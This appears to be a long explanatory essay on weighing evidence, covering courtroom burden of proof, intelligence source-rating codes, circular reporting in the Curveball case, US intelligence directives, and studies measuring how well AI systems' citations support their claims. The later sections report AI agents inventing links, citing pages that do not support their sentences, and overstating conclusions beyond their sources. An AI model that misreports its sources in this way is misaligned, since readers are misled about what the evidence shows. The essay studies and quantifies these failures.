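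Many of these rules depend on an opposing party to challenge the evidence. The hotel has the slips checked, questions the laundry's witnesses and objects to its hearsay. If the hotel doesn't object, the court usually admits the hearsay. An agent's user rarely does any of this, so the agent has to look for contrary evidence itself. In that respect it is more like a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible, who may generally consider inadmissible material when making that decision.

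Courts exclude some evidence for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A court may refuse to hear what a client told a lawyer, even if the statement would settle the case, because people need to be able to speak freely to their lawyers. An agent may have its own reasons to respect confidentiality, but it should not assume that evidence is weak just because a court excluded it.

Courts also have to reach a verdict, and they use the burden of proof to reach it. The laundry has to prove the higher price, and the hotel has to prove that it paid. If the evidence makes each claim 45% likely, both fail, and the court orders the hotel to pay $23,400, as if the price had been $1.30 and the hotel had paid nothing. If the two questions are independent, the probability that both findings are correct is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. An agent with the same evidence should leave both questions open.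 If it later reads the judgment, it can assert what the court ordered, but not that the hotel never paid.

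## How intelligence analysts rate sources and detect repetition

A court can use the burden of proof to decide a case when the evidence is inconclusive, but intelligence analysts have no such rule. They write for officials who may have to act on a doubtful report within hours, and they usually can't question the person it came from. They therefore try to show how far each report can be trusted, often by rating the source and the information separately.

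### The Admiralty system

British naval intelligence developed the best-known rating scheme during the Second World War. NATO adopted it, so it goes by two names, the Admiralty code and the NATO system. Whoever passes on a report adds a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
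| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record. The number is the rater's estimate of how likely this report is to be true, given what else they know. An F or a 6 means the rater has no basis for a judgment, so a new informant gets an F however honest they seem.

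Raters are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. If a harbour pilot who is usually right says a ferry line will close, but the company has just ordered two new ships, the report might get a B4. An anonymous letter that gives the time a ship docked might get an F1 if the port's radar log shows the same time.

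The grades are vague. In the US Army's version, which Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, C and D sources have both provided valid information in the past and differ only in whether the rater has "doubts" or "significant doubts". A single letter also can't express both rates that Schum's analysis of chains requires: how often a source reports things that happened, and how often it reports things that didn't. The same letter covers every subject, although the pilot may know a lot about ships and little about company finances.

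### Why agreement is a weak test

The number depends heavily on whether other information agrees with the report. Under an older NATO standard, information got a 1 if it came from a different source than the existing information on the subject. A newspaper and a blogger who copied it are different sources, so a copied story could qualify. The US Army's wording is "independent sources", which is better, but the rater still has to find out whether the sources are independent.

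The same standard gave a 5 to information that conflicted markedly with a target's established pattern of behaviour. A true report of unexpected behaviour could therefore get a worse rating than a false report of expected behaviour.

Agreement can also make an analyst count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is 80% likely, receives a report that agrees, and marks the report "probably true" for that reason alone. If the analyst then treats that mark as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%, although nobody has learned anything. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it trusts a page because the page matches its memory, then trusts its memory more because the page confirms it.

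### Do raters keep the two scales apart?

In a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace, raters mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Work by Miron and colleagues in 1978 suggested that raters may use the source's reliability as a clue to the information's credibility, but not the reverse. Some correlation is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often. But if raters base the number only on the letter, readers will mistake one judgement for two.

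Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In the first, they saw differently rated reports about two camps and chose which camp the enemy was more likely to attack. In the second, they gave a probability for each code. In about a third of cases, the probabilities a captain gave were tied or contradicted that captain's choice.

Researchers later asked 74 Canadian and British analysts to judge codes on scales from 0 to 100. The analysts thought that E1 information (unreliable source, confirmed content) was slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information (reliable source, improbable content), but they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy. Which part of the code counted for more depended on whether the researchers asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. The analysts saw only codes, not reports, so the experiment doesn't show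 how they would treat a real message.

It is less clear whether conflicting codes make judgements unstable. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that analysts who rated the same code twice were less consistent when its letter and number disagreed. But in the experiment with 74 analysts, which used a different formula for consistency, analysts were least consistent when the letter and number agreed.

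Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, argue that such schemes hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They propose that raters give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the analysts who use it, and revise the rating as new information arrives. Raters can check numerical ratings later, since about 80% of the reports rated at 80% should turn out to be true. But numbers can also suggest more precision than anyone has, especially for a source with only two or three earlier reports. Revision seems the easiest of these proposals to defend. If a report got a 1 because a second source confirmed it, and that source turns out to have copied the first, the rater has to withdraw the 1.

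### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose an analyst thinks a factory is equally likely to make missile parts or not. An informant would report missile parts 80% of the time if the factory makes them and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so such a report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The report turns odds of 1 to 1 into 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%.

Two more informants with the same error rates make the same claim. If all three learned it independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the probability is 98.5%. If the second and third only repeat the first, like the newsletter that copied another, the probability stays at 80%.

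Often the analyst doesn't know who copied whom. Suppose each of the later informants has a 50% chance of having copied the first. The likelihood ratio of each later report is then

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The odds after all three reports are 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 to 1, and the probability is 90%.

Too much agreement can itself be a bad sign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the informants are repeating one person and a 90% chance that they are all independent. The likelihood ratio of *n* matching reports is

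(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8^*n*) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2^*n*)

The probability that the factory makes missile parts is 95.2% after three matching reports and 95.4% after four, but only 89.8% after ten. Ten independent informants who are each wrong a fifth of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so unanimity suggests that they are relying on the same original evidence. This assumes that an informant who saw only tractor parts would have said so. If the analyst hears only from people who report missile parts, the reports will agree even if the informants are independent.

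Experiments on whether AI models notice a shared origin are recent, but editors of medieval manuscripts have long used shared mistakes to detect copying. Accurate witnesses agree on true details even when they are independent, so that agreement is weak evidence of copying. The same odd misspelling of a factory's name in two reports is stronger evidence. If two independent writers would both make that mistake once in 1,000 cases, and a copyist would nearly always repeat it, the misspelling multiplies the odds of copying by almost 1,000.

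### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress in a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint assessment by all of them) that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found neither. A presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the claim about mobile plants had rested almost entirely on one man, whom the agencies called Curveball.

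Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him but did not let American officers do so. It passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without establishing whether he was truthful. An analyst who searched the files would have found many detailed, consistent reports that all traced back to him.

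The estimate drew on a few other people, but they added little. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified one of them, a defector, as a fabricator. Nobody withdrew his original report, and it still contributed to the estimate five months later.

Some evidence did contradict Curveball. He had described trailers driving in and out of a building, but satellite pictures showed a wall in the way. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it up to deceive them. They could save the claim by changing an assumption, as Duhem would have predicted. The commission also reported that, in the autumn of 2002, a German official had warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. People at the CIA later disagreed about how far the warning had been passed on. In 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

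General principles also misled analysts. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. Analysts reasonably suspected that it was hiding one again, but that suspicion made a weak report look like confirmation.

### Judgements built on judgements

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the same estimate. Its July 2004 report identified a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments".

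The case that Iraq had chemical weapons contained a chain of this kind. Satellite pictures showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts inferred that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and from this that it had started making them again. The estimate also said that Iraq had added much of its stockpile within the past year. But such trucks had other uses. The Robb–Silberman commission also found that American satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often, which could by itself make activity there seem to increase.

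Suppose each of the three inferences was 80% likely to be right if the one before it was right. The probability that all three were right is then 0.8³, or about 51%, but an analyst who treats the first two as established facts will report 80%. If one of the inferences was wrong, the stockpile could still have existed, but the trucks were no evidence for it.

Unlike circular reporting, layering doesn't require anyone to repeat a claim. An AI agent can do it alone in a long task if it notes "the company probably moved to Leeds" at one step and searches for "the company's Leeds office" at the next. The agent should keep the "probably" in its notes.

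### Directives 203 and 206

In December 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform act that required someone to ensure that analysis was objective and properly argued. Belfer Center (2024) says the act incorporated the findings of the 9/11 commission and the weapons of mass destruction (WMD) commission. But the WMD commission, known as Robb–Silberman, did not report until March 2005, so the Belfer Center may have confused it with the Senate committee.

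The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, turned the requirement into two directives in 2007 and replaced both in 2015. Under Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must express likelihood in a fixed set of terms. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can't put a phrase such as "low confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood, so they might write: "The port will probably close this year. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant." The two can't be completely separate, though, because an analyst with very little evidence could hardly justify a probability of 99%.

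Analysts must also distinguish between underlying information, assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In the chemical weapons case, "the trucks are there to handle chemical munitions" would have appeared as an assumption, and readers could have seen how much depended on it.

Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. They can therefore cite a translation or a laboratory's interpretation where the raw material would be useless to the reader. They must also describe what affects the quality of a source, such as its access to the facts, its motives and the age of its information. If a crisis leaves no time for this, they can send out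 the assessment without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

Analysts can also include a source summary statement, which covers the evidence as a whole and identifies which sources matter most, which ones conflict and which "are meaningfully corroborative". A reader could learn from it that nine citations lead back to one engineer in Germany, but Directive 206 "strongly" encourages the statement without requiring it. An agent's report would benefit from the same kind of statement, since a list of links doesn't show how many original sources are behind them.

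Neither directive has changed much since. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. Amendments to Directive 203 added annual training for analysts and strengthened the office that hears complaints about bias. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of published directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the 2015 versions of both.

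### Secret sources with one origin

It is harder to trace reports to their original sources when agencies have to hide who those sources are. If a report identified an informant as the deputy manager of a certain factory, a leak could get that person killed. The officers who handle informants therefore describe them vaguely, and may change the description from one report to the next. In February 2004 Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, told staff that this had misled analysts working on Iraq. They had believed that several sources corroborated each other, but the operations side had described a single source in different ways.

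The citations that Directive 206 requires don't fully solve this problem. An endnote names the agency that published a report, or the country whose service supplied it, so if the same informant sells a story to two allied services, the endnotes show two countries. The readers least able to check a claim also get the least information about its source, because analysts can remove details from copies for readers with lower clearances, and agencies remove all the sourcing before they publish an assessment.

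A permanent code name for each informant would show analysts when two reports came from the same person without telling them who it was. But someone who collected every report under one code name could work out who had access to all those facts. It may be safer to let a few people with full access compare the identities and tell analysts only whether two reports share an origin. That helps only if an allied service will reveal its informant to them, which the Germans were reluctant to do with Curveball.

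An AI agent faces a milder version of this when two newspapers each quote "a person familiar with the talks". Both may be quoting the same official, and neither will name its source. The agent should allow for that possibility and avoid writing that "multiple sources confirm" the story, unless it has a specific reason to think there are two people, such as accounts that differ in ways a single witness's would not.

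### Rules for AI output

AI can add to the repetition if a model summarises three reports and an agency circulates the summary without labelling it, because an analyst may count it as a fourth report. Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore requires agencies to inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice if it would endanger operations, security or the protection of sources. They must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, and design AI systems so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI.

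More detailed instructions had come in December 2024, in a standard on citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers both generative AI and models that classify data. Pangea Research explains in a guide for practitioners that analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, since a different prompt, setting or model version can change the result. These details make an output easier to reproduce, but readers still need the documents the model used to check whether the output is true.

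The same standard covers companies that resell other people's data. If a provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. Without those details, one social media post that reaches an analyst through two commercial platforms looks like two pieces of evidence.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief welcomes Directive 505 but argues that the analytic standards themselves should cover the data that go into a model, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. As they do, the issue becomes more pressing, because more of the reports analysts receive will have passed through a model, and two summaries that agree may come from the same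 model reading the same page.

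## How well AI systems' citations support their claims

AI agents add links to their answers so that readers can judge the evidence. Suppose an agent writes that new bus lanes in a town cut journey times by 12%, and links to a web page. The page may not exist, or it may give the saving as 12 seconds. The 12% figure may come from an advertisement by the bus company, even though the council has published its own measurements. Or the page may be the council's report, but the agent has left out that journey times fell by 12% on only one route and didn't change on the other five.

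Researchers have measured four kinds of failure: links that are invented or dead, pages that don't say what the sentence attributes to them (poor citation fidelity), pages that are the wrong kind of source for the claim (poor source suitability), and conclusions that are stronger than the evidence as a whole (overstatement).

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang carried out an early audit of AI search engines in 2023. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences in the audit, but Seo and colleagues describe the same figure as a share of cited statements. The difference matters because sentences without citations count as failures in the first measure and are excluded from the second. Anyone comparing a new result with this baseline should check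 the 2023 paper first.

### Links to pages that don't exist

Rao and colleagues tried to load the pages that ten models had cited in answers to research questions. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of addresses failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% were also missing from the archive. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated, which pushes the hallucination figures up.

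They also report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for models that search more briefly. But they tested only two such agents. Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Most of the addresses in the average came from Google's agent, which cited about 113 per question.

Those ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer figures are mostly lower. Amani and colleagues applied the same classification to conversations donated by users of four chatbot services and to their own tests of newer models, and classed 1% to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated. But dead links are still common in some systems. Seo and colleagues found that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations had dead links, with rates above 14% for both Google models they tested. In one case, a model cited the US government's Fifth National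 Climate Assessment at an address the government had shut down months earlier.

Broken links are the easiest citation failure to fix, because a program can test a link without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program and let them replace the links that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment, but most of those in a sample worked in an ordinary browser. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had just flagged.

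A working link can lead to a copy of an article instead of the original. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Some tools invented links, and some linked to syndicated or copied versions. An accurate copy supports a claim as well as the original does, but it may not show who did the reporting.

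### Whether the page supports the sentence

AI systems often cite working, relevant pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched the cited pages, and asked another language model to judge each citation. For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the pages were relevant. But the judge found that the page supported the facts in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest rate among these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. The other three models, which anyone can download, produced a usable cited report for at most 40% of questions.

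Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but the study probably used fewer. Each model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is what we would expect if every model had answered 30 questions.

Seo and colleagues ran a much larger test. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming, to ten models from five companies. The answers contained 761,495 citations that they could check. A language model rated the fidelity of each citation from 1 to 5, and they counted a 1 or 2 as a failure. The failure rate was 30.6% overall, and ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Usually the cited page either fully supported the sentence that cited it or contained nothing like it.

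A reader sees a whole answer, which may contain many citations. Claude Sonnet misreported its source in only 13.1% of citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers had at least one that failed. If failures occurred at random and every answer had the average number of citations, the share would be about

1 − 0.869^12.7 ≈ 83%

The real share is lower, probably because failures cluster in some answers and because Seo and colleagues couldn't check every page.

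When a citation doesn't support a claim, the claim may still be based on something the agent found. Amani and colleagues divided answers into single claims and looked for support in everything the search had returned. The citation right after the claim supported it for 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the system. The total includes claims with no citation next to them, so these aren't fidelity rates. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. An agent could fix those claims by adding the right link.

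At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. The lower score is consistent with models having written many of the unsupported claims from memory. It also suggests that a missing source is a useful warning sign, though many unsupported claims will still be true.

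Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear with its search results, did better than most of these systems. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that they cite credible sources but that about 11% of their claims are unsupported. A brief answer to an everyday question is probably easier to support than a long research report. In medical papers, people also misreport about 17% of what they cite.

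### Why the measured rates differ

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages failed to support Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% of cases, whereas Seo and colleagues put the failure rate for Claude Haiku at 12.3%. The two studies used different questions and defined failure differently. Seo and colleagues accept a sentence with a middling score. Onweller and colleagues reject a sentence if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention the fact or leaves the judge uncertain. If the bus page says that journeys became faster but gives no figure, the citation fails this test. It also fails if the page says that journeys became 12% slower, although that would mislead the reader much more.

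A checker also has to decide which sentences a citation is meant to cover. The program that Onweller and colleagues used applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which is often what the writer intended. But if a paragraph has four sentences and the link supports only the last, the program can record three failures that a human reader might not.

The judge may see only part of the page. For the relevance check, Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, which is less than two printed pages. They don't mention a cut for the factual check, where truncation can have a large effect. Suppose the cited pages support 90% of sentences, but the judge sees the supporting passage in only 60% of those cases. The measured support is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

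Some pages never reach the judge, such as the many forum pages that Seo and colleagues couldn't download. They argue that this makes their rates too low, because these pages are the most doubtful sources. That makes sense for suitability but is less convincing for fidelity, since models may quote a forum post as accurately as a government page.

Judges also make mistakes, and these don't simply cancel out. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported citations, *m* the probability that the judge accepts an unsupported one, and *f* the probability that it rejects a supported one. The measured share is

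*u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

If *m* and *f* are both 10%, a true share of 50% is measured as 50%, but a true share of 5% is measured as 14%. Studies of accurate systems are therefore the most likely to exaggerate the problem. Seo and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o mini, with human raters on 200 samples for each kind of rating and found good agreement. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but don't give an agreement rate.

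### How errors enter a long report

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citations. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (uses of a tool such as search) and measured the share of citations whose page supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
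| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, though more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to cite the wrong one for a fact.

The direction of the result is probably right, since both models got worse, Claude at almost every step. The size of the effect is less certain. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations are behind each figure, and 78.6% could be just 11 out of 14. Longer reports may also have longer passages before each link, which would cause more failures under the program's rule for assigning links to sentences. The experiment also doesn't show that searching less makes a report more accurate or useful, because a short report with a few obvious claims is easy to support.

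Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source deep research systems to find which step introduces errors. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from what the searchers found, and an orchestrator agent writes the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or it lacked the right citations.

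Agents made the fewest mistakes when they summarised a single document. The error rate was 0.9% in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which uses a weaker model. In Nvidia's AI-Q, search agents summarised all the pages from a search together, and 62.0% of their sentences contained a mistake. The rate rose to 70.8% in the notes by AI-Q's researcher agents.

Not all of these errors survived into the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in the reports were content that the agent's material didn't support. The rest were mainly sentences that matched the material but had missing or incomplete citations. A reader who follows the link can't tell the two kinds apart, because the page doesn't support the sentence in either case.

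Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. With each change, the share of claims that the citations supported rose from about 64.5% to about 70%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the improvement could be chance. But the improvement with the extracts fits the model of retelling, because they remove one retelling between the page and the orchestrator.

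### Whether the page is the right kind of source

A faithful citation can still lead to a poor source. Under Seo and colleagues' grid, 27.1% of citations came from a kind of publication unsuited to the subject. This rate was nearly twice as high for subjects that can affect a reader's health or finances as for other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations and companies 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research.

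The models that chose the best sources were often not the ones that reported them most accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misreported the page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A user would have to open the cited pages to see that Haiku reported them more accurately. In one example, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models gave the same answer but cited different sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it correctly, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, most or all of which didn't support the text.

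Within this collection, a citation that misreports its page is no more likely than any other to come from an unsuitable source. The share that fails on at least one of the two measures is therefore about

1 − (1 − 0.306) × (1 − 0.271) ≈ 49%

A test of fidelity alone would miss many of these.

Models from the same company had similar scores, and the company accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability. Seo and colleagues think the cause is the search engine, which determines what pages the model can choose from. Companies also train their models differently, so the comparison can't isolate the search engine's effect. But their explanation fits the results for Perplexity's two models. The reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, misreported far fewer pages than the ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%) but chose unsuitable sources about as often.

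Human reviewers can sometimes tell whether a better source for a particular claim was available, which a grid of subjects and publication types can't show. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The government funds the service, and the University of Iceland runs it. Before a referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the EU, a Google Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once by searching the web and once from the service's own archive of expert articles.

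Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers (35%). Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The reviewers explained 77 of these flags in writing. The most common objections were that the source was partisan (17 comments) or an opinion piece (16), and 15 comments objected to a secondary report because a primary source was available.

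Those 15 comments don't show how often the service relied on secondary reports, because reviewers commented only on sources they flagged and may have accepted many secondary reports that were good enough. Still, knowledgeable readers raised the objection even though their form had no category for it. An agent that can't find the primary source can at least hedge the claim, as the LaunderBench rule requires.

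With the archive, which nobody had updated since 2013, the model answered the question in only 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% with web search. When the archive lacked material, the model's answer usually made that clear. Reviewers flagged a source in 6% of the archive-based answers, but they could flag archive articles only for being out of date, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 35%.

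In a separate experiment, listing trusted sites in the model's instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. An unlisted site isn't necessarily a bad source, but a written preference doesn't give an institution much control over what a model cites. Readers also get little warning, because answers with flagged sources did not read significantly worse or stray further from the question than the others.

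### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

An agent can cite good pages and report each one correctly, but still draw a conclusion that the pages together don't justify. Singha Roy and colleagues measured this with a method called SmoothScore. A language model first extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent searches the full text of the cited pages for supporting evidence, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores, from 1 to 5, how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence. At 1 it can stay as it is, at 2 it needs a caveat, and at 3 something important has to change, such as its scope or certainty. At 4 it needs major narrowing or rebalancing, and at 5 it needs replacing.

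One report, for example, claimed that a method for training AI across institutions without pooling their data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions having different kinds of data. The cited pages showed that the method only reduces the problem, and the report's conclusion scored 5. Other reports stated a result from one experiment as a general rule, or claimed the combined benefits of techniques that researchers had tested only separately.

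These are the results for one set of questions, with the share of cited pages that each system opened:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.4% | 2.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 28.9% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
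| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% | Not available |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research systems, and the GPT and Claude models are the most recent in any of these studies. The systems ranked in a broadly similar order on three other sets of questions.

The exact percentages depend on the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions themselves and agreed on the score for 58% of them. GPT-5 matched one of the researchers about as often, at 56%. But that researcher gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that high.

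GPT-5 may also have favoured Luna, which comes from the same company. In the sample, the human scorer's averages for Luna and DR Tulu were close, at 1.96 and 2.16, while GPT-5's were 1.71 and 2.60. Gemini Deep Research got the worst average from the human scorer and from every model that Singha Roy and colleagues tested as a judge, so its last place is more secure than Luna's lead.

SmoothScore also compares a conclusion only with the pages the report cites. A report on β amyloid in muscle could score well if it cited the four supportive papers and none of the six contrary ones. The method therefore measures only whether an agent was fair to the evidence it cited.

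### What happens when agents read their sources

Conclusions may lose their qualifications because the systems open few of the pages they cite. Luna worked almost entirely from search extracts, which had a median length of 585 characters, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. An extract that short may include a study's main result without its limits.

These figures only approximate how much the models read. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the Claude models may have seen much more than the 1% to 2% of pages they fetched in full. QUEST opened most of its pages, but a separate model read each one and returned only an extract and a short summary of the parts relevant to QUEST's query. QUEST still overstated more than half its conclusions, which suggests that an agent needs to read more of a page than the parts that match its query.

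Singha Roy and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Luna and Sonnet 5. They gave each model the full text of the pages that its earlier report had cited, turned off web search, and asked it to write the report again. In some runs they also added instructions to state the conditions under which a result held, point out disagreements between sources, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

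| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

For both models, the documents and instructions together reduced overstatement by more than the sum of their separate effects. A plausible reason is that a model can't report a limitation missing from the extract it was given, and even with the full document it may not mention the limitation unless asked.

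The instructions largely match the judge's criteria, so part of the improvement may come from cautious wording. But wording alone can't explain the result for Luna, since the instructions had little effect on Luna without the documents. Writing less doesn't explain the improvement either, since the new reports were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions.

In a related test, Singha Roy and colleagues asked Luna and Sonnet 5 to revise their drafts using either the full cited documents or only the passages that SmoothScore had extracted for and against each conclusion. The full documents came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. The passages were about a tenth as long for Luna and a fifth as long for Sonnet 5, but they improved the reports at least as much as the full documents did, according to a scoring guide written by experts. An agent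 that revises its draft may therefore need only a small part of each source, as long as that part includes the evidence against its conclusion. However, other agents had first read every cited document in full to find those passages.

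## Deciding whether another check is worth its cost

Models overstated less when they had the full text of their sources, but an agent that checked every sentence this thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and many of its checks would change nothing. The agent therefore needs to estimate the value of information, which is how much one more observation is expected to improve a decision, ignoring the cost of making that observation. A check is worth making if its value exceeds its cost.

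### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else the bettor knows as well. Under the theory Ayer was criticising, both are correct, yet any bettor would rather use the second.

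I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page paper. He proved that an ideal reasoner never lowers their expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) by looking at free evidence before choosing. Suppose the reasoner can choose among several acts *a*, and a free observation has possible results *e*. The expected utilities are then

choose now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

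look first: Σ P(*e*) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)]

After any observation, the reasoner can still choose the act that was best without looking, so the best choice after looking is at least as good. Averaging over the possible results proves the theorem. The expected values with and without looking are equal if the same act remains best after every result, so evidence has value only if it might change what the reasoner does.

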